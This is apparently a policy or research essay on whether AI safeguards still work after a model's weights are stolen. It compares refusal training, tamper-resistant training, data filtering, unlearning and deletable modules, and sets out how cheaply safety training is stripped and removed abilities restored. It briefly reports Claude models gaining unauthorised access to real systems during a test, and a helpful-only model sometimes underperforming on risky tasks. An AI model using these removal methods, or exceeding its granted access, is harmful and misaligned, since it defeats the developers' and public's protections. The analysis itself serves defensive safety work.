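The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A thief with one of the American models would therefore have had a much better hacking tool that month than anyone could download. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for a test, and a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

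Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 on biology. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI expert to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three did better than every pair with a specialist. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. The exercise was small and defensive. Fable 5's classifiers would still have passed most of these requests to Opus 4.8, whereas a thief would have the same help as the biologists.

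### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes trillions of words of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. It changes when the model uses an ability without removing it. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous reaction still contains the relevant chemistry knowledge, which it needs to answer harmless questions.

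Removing refusals requires no new knowledge. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which removal raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent but barely improved its ability on a security task, where its score rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

### What removal costs, and how complete it is

In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, reports that the model's refusal rate fell to about 1 percent. Ladish, one of the researchers, argued in a 2024 talk that no developer can prevent misuse by people who hold the weights.

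Newer models have not proved much more durable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. It graded their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model's grade rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller checks, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, so larger models did not seem to be safer. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models and found that refusals had not become uniformly harder to remove.

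Safety training can be removed almost completely. Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. Two were versions that other people had stripped of safety training and put online, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. People have stripped some large open models within days of release, and researchers have shown that removal works on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. However, some stripped models perform worse than the originals, and Hadley notes that nobody has publicly shown whether the newest and largest releases resist removal.

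There is no public test of a stolen closed model, so these results are an indirect guide. Anthropic's own helpful-only version provides some direct evidence. In Anthropic's tests, it still sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of risky biology tasks, but Anthropic concluded that this made no significant difference to the results. A thief might leave similar traces of refusal training in a stolen model and still get most of the help they wanted.

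### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive changes to the weights. Researchers have developed it mainly for open-weight models, but it would be just as useful after a theft. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of training.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes two well-known defenses against harmful fine-tuning. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who trains the model further, then adjusts the original weights so that the model still refuses after such training. SEAM links harmful and useful abilities, so that training the model to do harm also damages its general performance. However, a thief who ruins one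 copy of the weights can try again with another.

Testers usually measure tamper resistance by counting how many training steps it takes before a safeguard fails. In each step, a computer adjusts the weights after processing a small batch of examples. Testers also check how much the defence reduces the model's general ability. Casper and colleagues find a wide gap between the claims for these defences and the results of independent tests.

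| Safeguard | Further training it withstands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and current unlearning methods | Fails within dozens of steps |
| Tamper-resistant training, according to its developers | Often thousands or tens of thousands of examples |
| The best tamper-resistant training, according to outside testers | Several hundred steps |

The second row is measured in examples and the third in steps, so the gap is smaller than it looks. At eight examples per step, 300 steps would use 2,400 examples. Even so, outside testers have not confirmed the larger claims. By contrast, the models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which were trained on filtered data, appear to withstand more further training than earlier work had tested.

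Five of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with added defences, and all five still scored above 0.74. TAR, one of these defences, lowered the worst score the most, by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the TAR model answered only about 18 percent of the general test questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

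Kuo and colleagues found that simple attacks on models protected by TAR or SEAM raised the rate of harmful answers from under 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. Such failures probably happen because developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose one outside that range.

Several hundred training steps are not much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though the largest models would cost more. If the cost is $30 for a model with 8 billion parameters and grows in proportion to size, it would be about $10,500 for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about a third of the $30,000 that the 2025 example safety case allows a novice, but only 0.1 percent of the $10 million that RAND's SL4 attacker can spend. To raise the cost to $1 million,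 a defence would have to withstand about 95 times as much training. These figures cover only computing. The attacker also needs some skill and suitable training data, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle the data would be.

### What refusal training still does

While the developer holds the weights, refusal training gives incomplete protection against ordinary users, who can only send requests. The 27 models that Hadley tested fully refused 57 percent of the requests, although the testers asked each question only once and used no tricks. The models complied 17 percent of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose, and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same thing. Refusal training therefore needs help from classifiers and monitoring even before a theft, but it still stops many casual attempts and adds a layer that a user must get past.

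After a theft, refusal training may delay an unskilled thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Defences also work better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the amount of further training and made only 2 percent of the training data harmful, one carefully tuned defence lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A clumsy attempt can also damage the model. One attempt that aimed only for the most harmful answers cut a model's score on the general test from 59 to 18 percent.

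This delay protects the public only if the thief is unskilled and keeps the model private. If the thief shares the weights, one skilled person can remove the refusals for everyone else. If that takes three weeks of full-time work, or 120 hours, and 1,000 people then use the modified copy, the work comes to about seven minutes per user. By comparison, each user of a hosted model has to find or buy a working jailbreak, and may need another when the developer blocks it.

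The people most likely to steal the weights are also likely to be skilled. A state can employ machine learning experts, and many insiders with access to the weights are experts themselves. The delay matters most for a criminal group that is good at breaking into networks but knows little about AI, and such a group could pay someone to help.

### Relying on refusal training until a theft

One could accept all this and still argue that a safety case can rely on refusal training for the period before a theft. Every safety case assumes a particular setting, and a developer can withdraw the case when the setting changes. Until then, the safeguards reduce a real risk from a very large number of customers. Ignoring that benefit because it may end would make the risk estimate less accurate.

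The reply is correct about the period before the theft, but averages can make the safeguards look more protective than they are. If the chance of theft is again 10 percent a year and the model stays dangerous for three years, the safeguards would fail, on average, for 14 percent of that time, or about one day in seven. Anthropic's earlier estimate for public jailbreaks was similar, at most one day in five to ten.

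However, a theft defeats the safeguards permanently, while jailbreaks defeat them only intermittently. In the 27 percent of cases where a theft happens, the model remains dangerous for an average of 19 months afterward. The developer can also withdraw its safety case only if it notices the theft.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on which decision the safety case supports. If a company has already trained a model and is deciding whether to sell access to it, the weights exist either way. The company can therefore give refusal training and classifiers full credit for reducing misuse by customers, though it should add any extra risk of theft from running the model on more machines. A company deciding whether to train a model cannot set theft aside like this, because training creates the weights that someone might steal.

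The risk estimate for the second decision must include a figure for harm after a theft, and refusal training should lower that figure only for thieves who are unlikely to remove it. The best available evidence for the figure comes from tests on versions of the model without safeguards. Anthropic already runs such tests and could use them to estimate what a thief would gain. Developers can also try to remove their own safeguards before someone else does. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of harmful retraining before release. Hadley thinks a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether the safeguards of one of the largest open models can be removed. The developer of a closed model could do the same before its weights are stolen.

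## Whether capability limits survive a theft, and what they cost

A thief who removes refusal training gets access to an ability the model already has, but if a capability limit has kept that ability out of the weights, the thief has to add it.

A developer can limit what a model can do by filtering the training data, removing knowledge after training, or confining knowledge to parts of the network that are later deleted. It can also decide not to train the model. How much protection remains after a theft depends on how much work it takes to restore the missing ability, and on whether that ability can be separated from the rest of the model at all.

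### Filtering the training data

The fullest public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. The filter first searched each document for terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two such terms and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then scored the rest and discarded the dangerous ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, 8 to 9 percent of the total.

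The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. To avoid handling real weapons information, they tested the models on harmless facts close to it, such as how a bird flu virus mutated in an experiment on mammals. In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then did what a thief might do and trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens from the removed field, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards.

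Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's measurable harmful knowledge. Scores on tests of harmless capabilities did not fall significantly. The researchers did not test whether further training would undo the effect.

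It found that a good filter is hard to recognise in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the results worse when the team added it to the filter. A safety case therefore needs tests of the finished model, because a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth after document filtering. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

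That trend is encouraging, but it describes the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, and filtered models also improve as they grow. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by 0.196 without the filter and 0.071 with it. A safety case has to show that the filtered model's ability is low enough, which a wide gap does not establish.

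### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is easier to try because a developer can apply it to a finished model. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject, while leaving its processing of other text mostly unchanged. The model then answers questions on the forbidden subject badly.

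The dangerous knowledge mostly seems to stay in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* tested a related method called circuit breaking, then trained the models further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The knowledge quickly came back, so a thief would not need dangerous documents to restore it. The filtered models did not gain this knowledge from the same training.

Training on the forbidden subject undoes unlearning even faster. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after the most thorough token filtering as after unlearning with RMU. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, so a loose filter may be little better than unlearning.

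Another weakness of unlearning is that it starts from a model that has the dangerous knowledge, and a developer may keep that version as a backup or for research. A thief who steals it gets the knowledge without having to restore it. A company that relies on unlearning must delete the original or secure it as if no unlearning had taken place. Filtering the data before training creates no such original, and every later version of the model inherits the limit, including the helpful-only version that testers use.

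### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

In ordinary training, every document can change any of the model's weights. Gradient routing reserves a small part of the weights for a dangerous subject and lets documents on that subject change only those weights. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved about 2 to 3 percent of the components in each layer for biology. The method slowed training on everything else by 5 to 6 percent.

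Its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, the team trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Little Spanish remained because, once the network starts to use the reserved part for Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too. A filter with the same mistakes would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

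Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into a system called GRAM, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data, and the lost capability was harder to restore through further training than it was after unlearning. GRAM is meant to get several products from one training run. Roland and colleagues suggest switching modules on or off according to how far the developer trusts each user.

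That flexibility helps a thief, because the dangerous ability still exists in a file. A developer could store the modules separately under stronger security, but a small file is also quick to steal. A module that made up 2 percent of a 2.8-terabyte model would be 56 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about 75 minutes at 100 megabits per second, compared with 2.6 days for the whole model. For a safety case that has to hold after a theft, GRAM is as good as filtering only if the developer deletes the modules.

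### What it costs to put an ability back

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering more durable. After every 50 steps of training, they took one training step in reverse on the most medical of the filtered-out documents, which made the model less likely to predict such text. The table compares their results with two of the earlier experiments.

| Study and model size | Subject | Method | Tokens needed to restore it |
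|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Biology | Unlearning | 13 million |
| | | Strict filtering | 92 million |
| | | Deletable parts | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters | Medicine | Filtering | 0.10 million |
| | | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | | Filtering with reversed steps | 2.09 million |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | Dangerous biology | Filtering | Up to about 305 million |

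The reversed steps made the limit 20 times as durable, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the model's training data. Further training undid the limits set by every method in that study.

The figures for filtering alone differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably in part because the studies define restoration differently. Glarou and Jaggi count the ability as restored when the model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, which it may achieve partly by learning the style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether the model can answer factual questions. A developer should therefore measure durability on the ability it is worried about rather than borrow a figure from another study.

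Even the most expensive of these attacks costs little. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model for less than $80 of computing, and they estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. A single run of that attack costs about $50. If the cost grew in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost about $20,000, which is within the $30,000 budget that the 2025 example safety case assumes for a novice.

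Training data may be harder to get than computing power. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the dataset used in its attack, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and that real weapons information would probably be harder to assemble. Data is hardly an obstacle for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

A developer that filters its training data also creates a collection of the documents a thief would want. The *Deep Ignorance* team chose not to publish theirs. An intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to reach the removed documents, so the developer should delete them or store them elsewhere.

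A limit that some thieves can undo may still be valuable. Suppose that it cuts the risk to a tenth unless a thief restores the ability. In the earlier worked example, theft contributed 0.542 percentage points of risk and everything else contributed 0.073. If thieves who can restore the ability account for 30 percent of the risk after a theft, the new total is

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) × 0.542% + 0.1 × 0.073% = about 0.21%.

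That is a third of the original 0.61 percent but still twice the 0.1 percent threshold. To meet the threshold, the developer would have to reduce the 30 percent to about 8 percent. This is difficult because, as with refusal removal, one skilled person can restore the ability for everyone by sharing the result.

### Search tools and strong reasoning

Some thieves will not need to retrain the model, because they can put the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* also gave its models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of the research paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still understand and use information in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination held up when the attackers both retrained the model and supplied the information. A search engine can supply that information automatically.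 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, likewise concludes that online search limits what changes to training can guarantee.

*Deep Ignorance* offers a partial answer, arguing that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact in a single paper, but less convincing when the model combines dozens of papers or works out why an experiment failed.

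A strong model might also work out the missing knowledge from what it is still allowed to learn. One participant in the online discussion *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* replies that removing the knowledge would still help, because the model might have to read millions of tokens of virology each time to make up for the gap. This would slow a thief with little computing power more than it would slow a state.

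Maiwald and colleagues provide some evidence that allowed data can partly replace forbidden data. They gave a filtered model extra training on measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 percent of its original gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests and 33 percent on a separate set. An unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed ahead, so viral data still mattered.

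Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. The controlled experiments here used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, none of which was a strong reasoner. So a developer of a leading model would have to test this itself.

### The cost to legitimate science

Filters also remove knowledge that scientists need. The test questions in *Deep Ignorance* cover topics such as which modified viruses best carry genes into cells, which matters for gene therapy as well as for misuse. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

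Filtering out one subject usually does the most unintended damage in neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too strictly mainly hurt harmless chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filter for medicine slightly reduced performance in biology but had no visible effect on other sciences. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as it raised the error on medical questions.

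These losses are modest for most customers but much larger for a vaccine developer, who wants the virology that the filter removes. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving trusted users a database of the removed knowledge, which the model could consult when answering them. The weights would stay limited, but the database would be small, valuable and also at risk of theft. The alternative is to give trusted users a second, unfiltered model, which a thief would take instead.

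Outsiders can't easily tell how the leading companies make this trade-off. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that these companies could afford such filtering but were "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered out. A safety case that relies on a filter should at least state what the filter removed and how the developer checked the result.

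### Testing a limit as if the weights were stolen

OpenAI ran the best public example of such a test before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, when it tried to make the larger version of the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain the model extensively but could not build one as good from scratch. A state that stole a set of weights would have at least these resources.

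The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for cyberattacks. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist datasets, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

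| | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open models | Usually the best, by a small margin | Not tested |
| Main remaining weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | General skills such as managing time and using tools |

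In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability. OpenAI expects a model at that level to give novices meaningful help with known biological weapons.

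OpenAI did not retrain DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 for its comparison, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added, which is an error on the side of caution. The test was less cautious about filtering. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, but it did not later train the model on the removed documents. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable.

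Wallace and colleagues also found little sign that reducing the biology data had worked. With refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by adding such data back. Or the filter may have been too weak to matter. OpenAI could have tested which explanation was right by retraining the model on the removed documents.

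In 2026, Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on the same proteins they had removed. Glarou and Jaggi retrained theirs on medical papers from a separate collection, using the training settings that worked fastest. However, both studies used small models that nobody would use as a general assistant.

A developer of a closed model could combine the two approaches. It could give a team the weights, the discarded documents, a search engine and a budget matching that of the thieves it cannot keep out, then compare the resulting model's performance with that of an unfiltered model. It would have to repeat the test as methods improve, since a thief can keep the weights and apply better methods later.

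### Abilities that are hard to separate

The main limit of this approach is that it works only for abilities that a developer can remove without ruining the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for very narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that part of this pattern arises because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge.

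Biology is therefore a good candidate for filtering. Someone who wants help with accounting or programming loses almost nothing if the model knows little virology. But the experiments mostly measure knowledge of facts, and a biological attack also requires planning and troubleshooting, which draw on general reasoning that no filter removes.

Cyberattack skills are harder to separate from useful ones. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering training data can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence. In OpenAI's test, the retrained gpt-oss failed mainly because it mismanaged its time, misused its tools and gave up too early, and only rarely because it didn't know enough about hacking. Developers are working to fix these weaknesses because customers want models that can complete long tasks. As they succeed, their models will probably get better at attacks, even if the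 training data contains nothing about hacking.

GRAM's removable cybersecurity module shows, however, that some cybersecurity knowledge can be separated from the rest of a model, at least in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Removing the module might hinder an attacker who needs to know how a particular kind of attack works. But the model would keep its skill at repairing software, which also helps attackers.

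AI research is probably the hardest capability to separate from useful ones. It consists largely of programming, mathematics, designing experiments and interpreting results, the same skills that make a model valuable to most technical customers. A developer could filter papers about training methods out of the training data, but a capable model could still read them through a search tool. A company that wants to automate its own research would also be removing the ability it had built the model for.

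A developer can therefore cite filtering in a safety case to argue that a stolen model would give little help with biological weapons, if retraining tests support that. Developers can't yet make the same argument about cyberattacks or automated research. If they want limits on those capabilities to hold after a theft, they have to build a weaker model.

### Training a model without releasing it

Deciding not to release a model is a much weaker limit than deciding not to train it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appears more capable than Mythos 5. According to the Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company has no plans to release it but uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

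Keeping such a model internal prevents misuse by customers and stops rivals from distilling it through a public interface. But someone could still steal the weights, and the thief would have a longer lead over open models than with a released model. The developer might also not know exactly what the stolen model could do. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

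Not training the model avoids all of this but sacrifices everything the model would have been useful for. For exploratory models, deleting the weights once the tests are finished sacrifices less. At the 10 percent yearly chance of theft in the worked example, weights that exist for one month have a 0.9 percent chance of being stolen, compared with 27 percent for weights kept for three years. Deletion doesn't help with models the company uses every day, such as Model 2.
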